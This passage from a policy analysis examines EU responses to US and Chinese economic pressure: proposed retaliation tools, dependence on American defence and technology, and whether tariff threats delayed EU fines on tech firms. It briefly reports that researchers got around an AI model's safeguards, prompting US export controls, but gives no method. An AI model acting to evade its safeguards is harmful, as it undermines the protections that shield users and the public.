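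France and Germany emphasize the tools more. In October 2026 they called for a new mechanism to respond quickly and forcefully to severe economic pressure. They did not name China but clearly had it in mind. Their argument is strongest for a sudden cut in supplies, when a factory may have only a few weeks of stock and a four-month examination would come too late.

The slow procedure cannot explain why the EU never opened an ACI examination in its dispute with the United States. The Commission could have begun one without a vote. Trump signed his memorandum on digital taxes and rules in February 2025. If the Commission had opened an examination then and used all the time the law normally allows, it could have had countermeasures in force by about May 2026.

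The EU suspended its €93 billion list of tariffs because its leaders preferred a 15% US tariff to a larger trade war. A lack of tools or votes explains this decision even less well, since the EU had a legal basis, a detailed list, a starting date and the support of 26 governments. The choice may have been sensible, because the cost estimates above suggest that retaliation would have been expensive for the EU and too weak on its own to force the US to change its policy.

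Services are different because the EU has legal powers to restrict them but would struggle to use those powers without hurting its own businesses. No vote has tested whether governments would accept that harm. Even leaders willing to act would need alternatives to the American services they wanted to restrict, so political will alone would not solve the problem.

### Proposals for faster retaliation

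The Global Trade Policy Observatory proposes keeping the Anti-Coercion Instrument but changing its early stages. The Commission would have to examine suspicious pressure when published indicators were met, and it would decide, instead of the Council, whether the pressure amounted to coercion. Governments would still control the countermeasures. The EU would also compensate the countries or industries that suffered most, which might make the others more willing to act.

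Zurstrassen and Schaupp propose a European version of Section 301. The EU's existing Trade Barriers Regulation applies only when another country breaks international trade rules. Their proposed law would let the Commission investigate other harmful practices and use the results in negotiations. They want more precise criteria than the American test of "unreasonable" conduct, so that companies could predict how the EU would apply it.

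On 9 December 2026 the Commission proposed a tool called ReadyEU as part of its DiversifyEU package. Commission vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said it would let the EU react immediately if another country threatened or attacked Europe economically, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai (2026). He argued that Europe was acquiring the tools of a power and now needed the reflexes to use them.

Under ReadyEU, which the EU is preparing, the Commission could act on a serious and imminent threat without having to prove coercion or damage to European industry, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *EU preparing ReadyEU to implement rapid tariffs, export blocking* (2026). It could impose tariffs, block exports, and restrict services or the European subsidiaries of foreign companies, even if those companies had done nothing wrong. The newspaper names pressure from the United States and China as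 possible targets. China Money Network's *EU Targets China Dependencies With New Trade and Economic Security Package* (2026) describes measures covering trade, investment and public contracts, a narrower range than the ACI allows.

The largest change is in the voting. Suppose 14 governments want to respond to a threat and 13 do not. Under the ACI, the Council could not find that coercion exists, because that takes at least 15 votes in favour. Under ReadyEU, the Commission could act anyway, because opponents would need 15 votes to stop it.

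This would help with threats that divide member states, such as pressure on one small country. It would probably make less difference against the United States. The €93 billion list already follows the same voting rule, and the EU has left it suspended since August 2025. A faster procedure could still improve the EU's position if Washington assumes any response on services would take a year. But the Commission would have to be willing to use it, and its members would still worry about American escalation.

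Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the ReadyEU proposal, according to HuffPost Greece (2026), and China Money Network expects national governments to demand more control. Zurstrassen and Schaupp warned in November that new instruments might not be ready until well into 2027. The next American tariffs, over excess capacity, will probably start in February or March, so if the EU retaliates, it will have to use the suspended list or the ACI.

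## How does reliance on US defence and technology limit the EU?

Faster retaliation would do little for the EU if the United States could respond by cutting military support or switching off technology that Europeans use every day. In the illustrative model, a 5% chance of a large security loss was enough to make the EU give up a rule. EU officials have said on the record that they weighed this kind of risk in 2025, but they were explaining a tariff deal, not a decision about digital rules.

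### What EU officials said about Ukraine and the trade deal

Sabine Weyand, the Commission's most senior trade official, said in August 2025 that the EU essentially had to accept the Turnberry deal because it feared the United States would abandon its security partnership with Europe. She said the EU had decided after an internal discussion that "we needed to hold the U.S. close to us in security terms". António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, said escalating a tariff dispute with an ally during a war on Europe's border would have been "an imprudent risk". The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *EU Security Concerns and the U.S.-EU Trade Deal* (2025) collects these and other statements from that summer.

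Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, went further, telling an interviewer that Trump had repeatedly hinted during the talks in Scotland that he could end support for Ukraine if Europe refused his demands. Lange's is the only one of these statements that describes an actual threat, and it is second-hand. He said Trade Commissioner Šefčovič had confirmed it to him. Von der Leyen, who made the deal, denied any link and said she had wanted predictability for business.

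All of them had reasons to give the accounts they did. Von der Leyen was defending the deal as a good one, which would have been harder if she had admitted that she signed it under a military threat. For Weyand and Costa, the war was a more respectable explanation than a weak bargaining position on trade. Weyand is still a fairly credible witness, because her account was awkward for her own employer and she also said the talks had not been a negotiation at all, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

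The EU had reason to fear losing American support for Ukraine, because the United States had stopped military aid and limited intelligence sharing for about a week in March 2025. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution quoted by Fortune (2025), concluded that the EU cannot escalate a trade conflict while it needs American weapons to keep Ukraine in the war. He inferred this from Europe's position and was not reporting what anyone had said in the trade talks.

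It is harder to show that the EU would have held out for better terms if it had felt secure. Japan and South Korea accepted the same 15% rate, but they also rely on American troops, so their deals don't show whether military or trade dependence led to the concession. Vietnam and Indonesia have no American defence guarantee, and both accepted higher tariffs that July, of about 20%. Their economies are much smaller than the EU's, but their deals suggest that dependence on the American market can produce a concession without any military threat. Lange thought a firmer approach would have led to a different result, but nobody can test that now.

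It is unclear whether the concession made the EU more secure. Weyand said the tariff deal had created a basis for working with Washington on other matters, including Ukraine. But in January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on six EU members over Greenland. By that summer, the White House had still not confirmed the security guarantees for Ukraine that its negotiators had agreed in January, according to *How the EU can turn Trump’s pro-Ukraine moment into concrete action*, an analysis by the EU's foreign policy institute, EUISS. The institute also expected the war against Iran to delay American weapons deliveries to Kyiv.

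American support might have fallen further without the deal. In the model, though, a concession is worth making only if it lowers the chance of the loss the EU fears, and there is little sign that this one did. In *Saving Ukraine requires talking tough to Trump on trade, too*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Riekeles reaches the opposite conclusion to Costa. He wants European leaders to threaten to disown the trade deal if it saves neither jobs nor Ukraine's sovereignty.

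### Did American politicians tie defence to platform rules?

Some American politicians have loosely linked US defence support to the EU's regulation of online platforms. In September 2024 JD Vance, then a candidate for vice-president, told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that American support for NATO should depend on Europe respecting free speech. He was objecting to a letter in which Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, had warned Elon Musk about X's duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. As vice-president, Vance told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that America could do nothing for governments that feared their own voters. His examples included EU officials who had talked about shutting down social media during unrest.

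In December 2025, a day after the Commission fined X, US deputy secretary of state Christopher Landau wrote on the platform that European countries ask for American partnership when they meet as NATO members, then pursue policies hostile to American interests when they meet as the EU. He listed censorship among those policies.

None of the three named a rule the EU should repeal or a military commitment the United States would otherwise withdraw. Lutnick's proposal on steel was much more specific, naming both the tariff and the digital rules he wanted softened. US trade threats against EU platform rules are therefore well documented, while the link to defence is mostly rhetoric. US law also prevents a president from withdrawing the country from NATO without the consent of Congress or a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

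US rhetoric about reducing military support may be enough to discourage some EU governments from backing enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). A US president can delay weapons deliveries or withdraw troops without leaving NATO, and eastern European governments would lose far more from that than they gain from the DMA. They could therefore prefer to avoid a dispute even if they thought such a move unlikely.

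### American cloud services, chips and AI models

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. The figures cover all of Europe, including the United Kingdom.

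The gap is wider for AI chips. By most estimates through 2025, the American company Nvidia had 80% to 90% of the market for the processors that run AI in data centres. The law firm Steptoe points out that no European company makes anything comparable. On current policies, the EU will have only 11.7% of the worldwide semiconductor value chain in 2030.

The leading AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. France's Mistral is the best-known European developer.

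How quickly a cut-off would hurt depends on the technology. A hospital whose cloud provider stopped serving it would be in trouble the same day. Nvidia chips already in European data centres would keep working, so a ban on new ones would cause damage over years. Users who lost access to an AI model could often switch to a rival model, or to one of the Chinese models that anyone can download and run, which no government can turn off remotely.

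A cut-off would hurt American companies too. With 70% of the European cloud market, the three big American providers earn roughly €43 billion a year from European customers, few of whom would come back after a deliberate shutdown. A general cut-off therefore seems unlikely, but one against a particular institution is more plausible. According to Steptoe, American sanctions have already forced the International Criminal Court in The Hague to abandon American digital services.

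### How the United States cut off two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, which was open to the public, has stronger safeguards, but Amazon researchers had found a way around them, and the government treated this as a threat to national security.

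The department used its export control powers, which let it require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. It can impose this requirement by private letter, without first publishing a rule. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says these letters normally concern particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. This letter applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

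Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by shutting the two models down for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

Europeans and Americans lost access to the models at the same time, but Americans regained access to one of them first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide from 1 July. For Mythos 5, Anthropic said only that it would work with the government to extend access to international partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

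For most European users, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and they could use older Claude models or competitors' products in the meantime. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had more to lose. Anthropic had offered it a place in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can find and repair flaws before attackers find them, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. The offer followed weeks of talks, and the order blocked it within days.

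The Commission responded mildly to the US export controls on Anthropic. Spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

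The order shows that the American government can withdraw an AI model from Europe overnight, without a hearing or a vote in Congress, though nothing suggests that Washington meant it as pressure on EU rules. The general tariff the government can still impose that quickly, under Section 122, is capped at 15% and expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it.

China's order barring its airlines from joining the EU's carbon scheme also complicates the view that the EU's power comes from its market, because the airlines could no longer decide for themselves whether to comply. The United States could do the same to AI developers. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The Trump administration now has its own framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but it has not published the terms. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,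 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could face contradictory orders from Washington and Brussels, and might keep its best model out of Europe to avoid choosing between them.

Using this power has drawbacks for the US. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought the government could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, warned that such limits could push Europe from mutual reliance towards a more defensive policy (Dinzeo, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*, 2026).

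### Who could use ASML as leverage?

Europe's best response to an American cut-off would be to withhold ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Steptoe suggests that the EU could stop deliveries under the ACI if the Turnberry truce fails, but this would be difficult to do.

The Commission cannot restrict ASML's exports on its own. EU law sets a common list of sensitive goods that need an export licence, but national authorities grant or refuse the licences, and in ASML's case the Dutch government decides. A member state may add its own controls only for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands did this for some of ASML's older machines in 2023, but it could hardly argue that protecting the DMA was a matter of public security. The EU could instead use the ACI, which doesn't depend on the Dutch alone but needs the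 votes of at least 15 governments. A majority could in theory outvote the Netherlands, but it is difficult to imagine one doing so over the country's most valuable company.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. An EU export ban limited to the United States would therefore slow new American plants without affecting Nvidia's main supplier. Extending the ban to Taiwan would hurt American AI companies, but it would also hurt European buyers of those chips and punish a government that had done nothing to the EU.

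ASML in turn depends on the United States, where it builds part of the light source for its machines. American politicians are trying to use that dependence through the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would require companies in allied countries to follow American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. According to the Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry*, firms that didn't comply would lose access to American components and intellectual property.

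Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the bill looked unlikely to pass until November 2026, when revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China strengthened its supporters. In his reading, the bill would in effect ban ASML from selling new machines to China, which provides about a fifth of the company's revenue, and from servicing the machines already there. China might then retaliate against the Netherlands. The White House would have discretion over enforcement, and Trump could still veto the bill.

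EU trade ministers discussed the dispute on 30 November, with Greer joining by video. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that cites Politico. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with key parts. After the meeting, Šefčovič said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He offered closer coordination and did not threaten retaliation.

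The Dutch government argues that export controls are a matter of national sovereignty. This is a sound defence against Congress, but it also limits what Brussels can do with ASML. So far the United States has made more use of ASML than the EU has. In 2019 the Netherlands stopped sales of EUV chipmaking machines to China after American lobbying, and in 2023 the Biden administration pressed it to restrict older machines as well.

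The EU's trade and security aims conflict here. The EU wants to protect ASML's sales, but it also worries about China's industrial power and is preparing its own trade measures against China. The Centre for European Reform thinks Europe and the United States could strike a bargain on a common China policy. ASML would probably still lose some business under such a bargain, but the Dutch would have had a say in it.

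### Why the AI Act stops at military AI

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The main reason is that EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act does cover systems that also have a civilian use, so if a police force adopts software designed for the battlefield, that software has to meet the Act's requirements.

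The EU therefore has no general rules for military AI that could spread through the market. Even if it did, Bradford's conditions would be hard to meet. The buyers are governments rather than consumers, and they write their own specifications. The largest is the Pentagon, and a supplier can easily build a different version for each army.

The EU still has some indirect influence over military AI. A company that sells one general-purpose model to both civilians and soldiers must still meet the Act's duties for the version it offers on the European market, and some of the testing this requires may carry over to the military version. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, does not finance lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. EU countries can also argue for limits at the United Nations, which held its first informal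 exchanges on military AI in June 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund newsletter *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The last two channels rely on money and diplomacy, and a common EU position on defence normally requires unanimity.

European governments often buy American technology for national security. France's domestic intelligence agency extended its contract with the American data company Palantir in December 2025. Germany's chose ArgonOS, a European competitor, in May 2026. The AI Act did not apply to either purchase insofar as the software is used only for national security.

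### Does technological sovereignty reduce dependence or provoke threats?

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic order, the Commission presented a package of measures for "technological sovereignty", by which it means the ability to run essential digital services without relying on outside suppliers. The package includes a second Chips Act, strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in energy, and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). CADA, which matters most for dependence on the United States, would sort cloud services for public authorities into four levels, and each government would decide which level its data needs.

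| CADA level | Main requirement | Could American providers qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in the EU | Yes, with local data centres |
| 2 | Audits and safeguards against foreign control | Yes, for example through a partnership with a European majority owner |
| 3 | No foreign control, and staff in line with EU requirements | Only if the Commission makes an exception for their country |
| 4 | Fully European development and control | No |

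Storing data in Europe is not enough to keep it from US authorities, because a 2018 US law lets them demand data that American companies hold abroad. The upper levels address this problem and the risk of a shutdown. But according to Harvard's Belfer Center, the highest level would cover only about 1% of public-sector data. Private companies could still use any cloud, unless the Commission later extended some obligations to particular sectors.

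The package also aims to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. That alone would not make Europe more independent, since American companies may own many of the new centres and Nvidia will probably supply the chips. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) explains that headline figures such as €200 billion for data centres by 2036 are mostly targets for attracting investment. Spread over ten years, €200 billion is €20 billion a year, half of the roughly €40 billion that Synergy Research Group estimates American cloud providers already invest in Europe each year.

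Critics think the whole approach is mistaken. ITIF's *The Case Against the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) argues that Europe's real problem is slow productivity growth and that protectionism would delay the adoption of useful technology. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, shares part of this concern and warns that sheltered European providers could become uncompetitive. It also gives the best reply to the critics, which is that for the most sensitive work, a weaker service may be better than one a government cannot trust.

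Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, has warned that the plans could jeopardise trade talks, according to Captain Compliance's *U.S. Warns Europe Its AI Sovereignty Push Could Trigger a Transatlantic Tech*, which relayed a Euractiv report. No Section 301 investigation opened by early November concerned the plans.

That may be because the Commission softened the package in advance. CADA is meant to make Europe less exposed to the United States, but according to the Belfer Center, it contains no explicit "Buy European" requirement because the Commission wanted to avoid American retaliation. Disagreement between member states was also an obstacle, as France had favoured a European preference and Germany a more open approach. In the same week, the Commission committed to joining Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, AI and critical minerals.

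In the model, the EU's plans raise the chance of a tariff now but only reduce the damage from a cut-off later. Parliament and the Council are still negotiating CADA, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption. New data centres and chip factories will take years more. Many of the protections will therefore arrive after Trump has left office in January 2029, while any retaliation could come as soon as the law looks likely to pass.

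The EU could shorten that gap by starting with its most critical services. Moving a defence ministry's files or a power grid's control software to a trusted provider costs far less than building a European rival to Amazon, and it gives the United States less to complain about. But it would not reduce Ukraine's need for American weapons, which was the dependence that Weyand and Costa cited.

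## Did the EU enforce its digital rules less under tariff threats?

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the European Commission fined four American technology companies a total of €4.66 billion, so enforcement did not stop when the tariff threats began. It is harder to say whether the fines would have come sooner, or been larger, without those threats. Journalists twice reported that senior figures in the Commission had held back a fine on Google because of trade relations with the United States. The Commission imposed the fine both times, after four days in the one case and about four months in the other.

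### The fines since January 2025

| Date | Company | Law | Breach | Fine | Share of group revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Apple | DMA | Stopped app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere | €500 million | 0.14% |
| 23 April 2025 | Meta | DMA | Made users either pay or let it combine their data for advertising | €200 million | 0.13% |
| 5 September 2025 | Google | Competition law | Favoured its own advertising technology | €2.95 billion | 0.9% |
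| 5 December 2025 | X | DSA | Misleading checkmarks, a poor advertising archive, obstacles for researchers | €120 million | Not public |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | DSA | Weak assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million | 0.4% |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | Poor control of unsafe and illegal products | €550 million | 0.4% |
| 23 July 2026 | Google | DMA | Favoured its own services in search (€460 million) and restricted app developers (€430 million) | €890 million | 0.25% |

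The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual turnover under the DMA and competition law, and 6% under the DSA. The 0.25% for Google's DMA fine comes from Trunzik (2026), *EU-Rekordstrafen*, and is a fortieth of the maximum. The other percentages are rough estimates based on the whole corporate group's revenue (PDD for Temu, Alibaba for AliExpress). X does not publish its revenue, but outside estimates mostly put it below €3 billion a year. That would make the fine at least 4% of turnover, though the share would be tiny if Elon Musk's other companies were counted too.

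None of the three DSA fines punished a platform for leaving a particular post online, although American officials mainly object to the law as censorship. In X's case, paid checkmarks exposed users to impersonation scams (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Temu decision relied heavily on deficiencies in the company's 2024 risk assessment, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. AliExpress had failed to supervise what its sellers offered (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

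Critics quoted in *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026) saw the size of Google's DMA fine as a sign that the Commission was being lenient. The Commission's 2018 fine against Google over its Android phone software gives them some support. It was €4.34 billion, more than 4% of the group's revenue the year before. But the Android practices had gone on for years, while the DMA's duties for gatekeepers began only in March 2024. Google's revenue had also more than tripled in the meantime, so a fine of the same size would be a smaller percentage of it.

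The Commission says it considered the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breaches. Its announcement does not include the calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether trade relations affected the size of the fine.

### American and Chinese platforms compared

If tariff threats slow enforcement, DSA cases against American platforms should take longer than cases against Chinese ones. The European Commission's list of DSA cases allows a rough comparison. The Commission took about 24 months from opening a case to imposing a fine for X, 28 for AliExpress and 19 for Temu.

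The X case does look slower when measured from the preliminary findings, when the Commission tells a company what it thinks the company did wrong. The Commission then took 17 months to fine X, compared with 13 for AliExpress and 10 for Temu. This is weak evidence of a delay, because there are only three cases and the X decision was the first under the law, so officials had no precedent to follow.

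The Commission has also settled with both Chinese and American companies. It accepted binding commitments from TikTok in 2024 and 2025 and from AliExpress in 2025. In November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by promising to make it easier to report illegal posts, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

The Commission has continued to open cases against American platforms. In January 2026 it began investigating X over its chatbot Grok, which had turned photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. She argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law here, it has little hope of enforcing it against more contested kinds of content. The case had no outcome by early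 December, but ten months was not yet slow compared with the other cases.

The timing of recent decisions also counts against the idea that the Commission enforces less when trade talks are delicate. On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods. On 3 December, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). On 8 December, Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026) reported that the Commission had named Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses as gatekeeper services under the DMA.

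### Küsters's count of DMA decisions

On 28 April 2026 the Commission published its first review of the DMA, calling the law "fit for purpose" and proposing no changes. It found that browser market shares had shifted after gatekeepers had to offer users a choice of browser, and that messaging services had begun to open up to one another. It acknowledged that gatekeepers had adopted approaches that might delay or limit the law's effect.

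In *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, a paper for the Italian think tank IAI, Küsters (2026) argues that the review overlooked a drop in enforcement. He used a database of DMA documents, maintained by researchers in Düsseldorf and Newcastle, that had 150 entries in mid-May 2026. He compared the months between the start of the gatekeepers' duties and Trump's return to office with the months after Trump's return. The counts below are his monthly rates for each type of document multiplied by the length of each period.

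| Document type | March 2024 to January 2025 (10.5 months) | January 2025 to May 2026 (16.5 months) | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal decisions | 14 | 14 | −37% |
| Press releases | 12 | 27 | +42% |
| Compliance reports | 7 | 12 | +9% |
| Other | 3 | 14 | Roughly tripled |
| All documents | 36 | 67 | +18% |

The Commission published more about the DMA per month after January 2025 than before, but its formal decisions fell from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. Küsters concludes that enforcement became "more communicative and less binding".

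The 37% fall is based on 14 decisions in each period, which is too few to rule out chance. Treating decisions as random events with a steady average rate within each period (a Poisson process) gives a later rate 0.64 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.3. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 70% fall to a 30% rise. If the true rate had stayed the same, the first period would still have had 14 or more of the 28 decisions about one time in six.

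Even this probably overstates how informative the numbers are, because the Commission often takes several decisions on one day. In March 2024, for example, it opened five investigations at once.

The result also depends on what counts as enforcement. The Commission imposed no DMA fines in the earlier period and two in the later one, on Apple and Meta, so counting only fines would show enforcement rising. After Küsters finished his count, the Commission took two binding decisions on what Google must share with competitors (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)). It then fined Google twice and added the two cloud services. Including these six decisions and the extra months gives a rate of about 0.86 decisions a month, almost exactly what Küsters found, though this omits any smaller decisions.

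Küsters's figure for workshops, where competitors and campaign groups can question gatekeepers about compliance, is less reliable. He reports that the number of workshop records fell by 67%, from 12 before Trump's return to four after it, but these totals cover periods of different lengths. The database's "pre-Trump record" appears to start in December 2020, when the Commission proposed the law. If so, there were about 0.24 workshops a month both before his return (12 in 49 months) and after it (four in 16.5 months).

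If all 12 had taken place after March 2024, the monthly rate would have fallen by 79%. But some of them were probably earlier, because the document types in the table account for all 36 entries from that period, and only three of those entries are in the "other" category, where workshops would most naturally belong.

Küsters writes that his data are consistent with political interference but do not prove it, and he names two rival explanations. One is that the law matured. A new law needs many decisions at the start, when the regulator settles which companies it covers. His vocabulary analysis fits this explanation. The earlier documents use words typical of disputes over gatekeeper status, such as "subsidiaries" and "rebuttal", while later ones more often use "dialogue", "effectiveness" and "evidence".

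The other is a shortage of staff in the Commission's competition department. A shortage should slow cases against every company, while a trade motive should slow mainly those against American ones. DMA cases offer almost no way to tell the two explanations apart, because six of the seven gatekeepers are American.

### Four days' delay over Google's advertising business

Reports about individual cases are more direct evidence. In February 2025 competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said she would decide the Apple and Meta cases in March (Meyer (2025), in *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*). The Commission fined both companies on 23 April, two weeks after Trump paused most of his new tariffs. Decisions like these often slip by a few weeks, so the delay is only weak evidence that tariff threats affected enforcement.

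The next delay is better documented. Ribera planned to announce a fine on Google's advertising business on Monday 1 September 2025, and Google learned of this the Friday before, but she did not announce it that day. According to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025), the EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%, and Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had asked questions about the fine. MLex reported that von der Leyen's team shelved the decision after Šefčovič opposed it. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) gave a similar account from its own sources.

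The Commission denied that Šefčovič had blocked anything and said it had not yet decided (Agence Europe's *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). Šefčovič came closer to confirming that he had, saying that he supported the investigation and that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts (2025), in *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*). Trade concerns probably caused the delay, since three news organisations agree.

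The Commission still imposed the fine on 5 September, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, before the United States formally lowered the car tariff later that month. The intervention doesn't seem to have reduced the fine either, since Reuters' sources had expected a modest one.

Defying Washington was relatively easy in this case because the US Justice Department was pursuing Google over the same business. According to MLex, the department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, conveyed that the advertising cases should stay separate from the trade talks. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, still called the delay an alarming precedent because a trade commissioner had been able to hold up a competition decision.

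### Four months' delay over Google and the DMA

The Commission opened its DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024. Under the law, it must aim to reach a decision within 12 months. It took 13 months to decide the Apple and Meta cases and 28 months to decide the Google case.

Most of that 15-month gap is unrelated to the reported intervention, because Google received its preliminary findings in March 2025, about nine months after the other two companies received theirs. Google's case then took another 16 months, compared with about ten for the others, so the final stage accounts for roughly six months of the gap.

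On 21 April 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Commission had postponed a planned fine on Google. The competition department had found breaches in search and in the Google Play app store, and the fine had been due in March, according to Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’*. Von der Leyen reportedly stopped the fine personally (heise online's *Halt of Google fine*). In May the Austrian newspaper Der Standard reported that she had wanted to avoid antagonising Trump, according to PPC Land.

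All of these reports rely on unnamed sources. The campaign groups that protested to von der Leyen on 5 May acknowledged in their letter that nobody had confirmed the decision to delay (Check My Ads, 2026). Küsters takes the claim from a newspaper article by Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, and that article cites the same kind of media reports. A request for the Commission's internal messages has not settled the matter. One reply carries the file name "no documents held" (da Silva, in *Exchanges between Commission President, DG Competition and College of Commissioners*), but a lack of documents would not rule out the president having stopped the decision by telephone.

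The Commission gave a different reason for the delay. Spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that it was more interested in getting Google to comply than in "simply issuing a fine" (Reuters (2026)). This explanation has some support, since by July Google was testing changes to its search results and had changed its terms for app developers, which the Commission described as progress (European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026)). But the Commission may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, which waiting helped it do.

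The decision of 23 July shows that the reported intervention only delayed the fine. The Commission may have been waiting for the EU to finish approving the Turnberry deal, which it did in June. It was not waiting for American pressure to ease, because that pressure had not eased by the time of the decision.

Publicity probably made it harder for the Commission to drop the case. At the end of April, the European Parliament passed a resolution demanding that the Commission finish its DMA cases without regard to politics, and more than 20,000 people signed an appeal.

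It is unclear whether the delay also reduced the fine. Handelsblatt first reported that the fine would be in the single-digit billions of euros, but by late May it expected one in the high hundreds of millions. The final €890 million may be slightly or much less than originally planned. Either Google's concessions or trade pressure could explain a reduction.

### The Commission's denial and its talks with Washington

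In August 2025 the Commission wrote to digital-rights advocate Jan Penfrat that the trade negotiations "have no bearing on" its work to make gatekeepers comply (European Commission's *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement* (2025)). The advertising fine stalled less than four weeks later. That fine fell under competition law, so the delay did not strictly contradict the letter, but the same commissioners approve both kinds of decision. The senior officials who signed the letter work in the departments that run DMA cases, and they may have described their own work accurately, since the reported interventions came from above them.

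In June 2025, Ribera told Handelsblatt she was open to a "dialogue" with companies and political forces about problems with the rules, but would not let other countries tell the EU what laws to have (Agence Europe). By April 2026, American and EU officials were discussing the DMA. Küsters sees such talks as a concession that gives Washington a way to influence pending cases. American lawmakers object to them because they think the talks benefit the EU, and call them a "delay tactic".

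Explaining the DMA to a foreign government is ordinary diplomacy, but discussing a fine with that government before the Commission has decided it would give the government a say in the decision that Google's European competitors don't have.

The United States has also used the EU's own courts. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have its fine annulled, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). If X wins on legal grounds, the EU will lose the fine without having given in to a threat.

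### When would a trade motive be unlawful?

EU judges can annul a decision for misuse of powers if an authority took it exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the one it was given the power for. The DMA lets the Commission fine companies to keep digital markets fair and open to competition, not to protect car exports.

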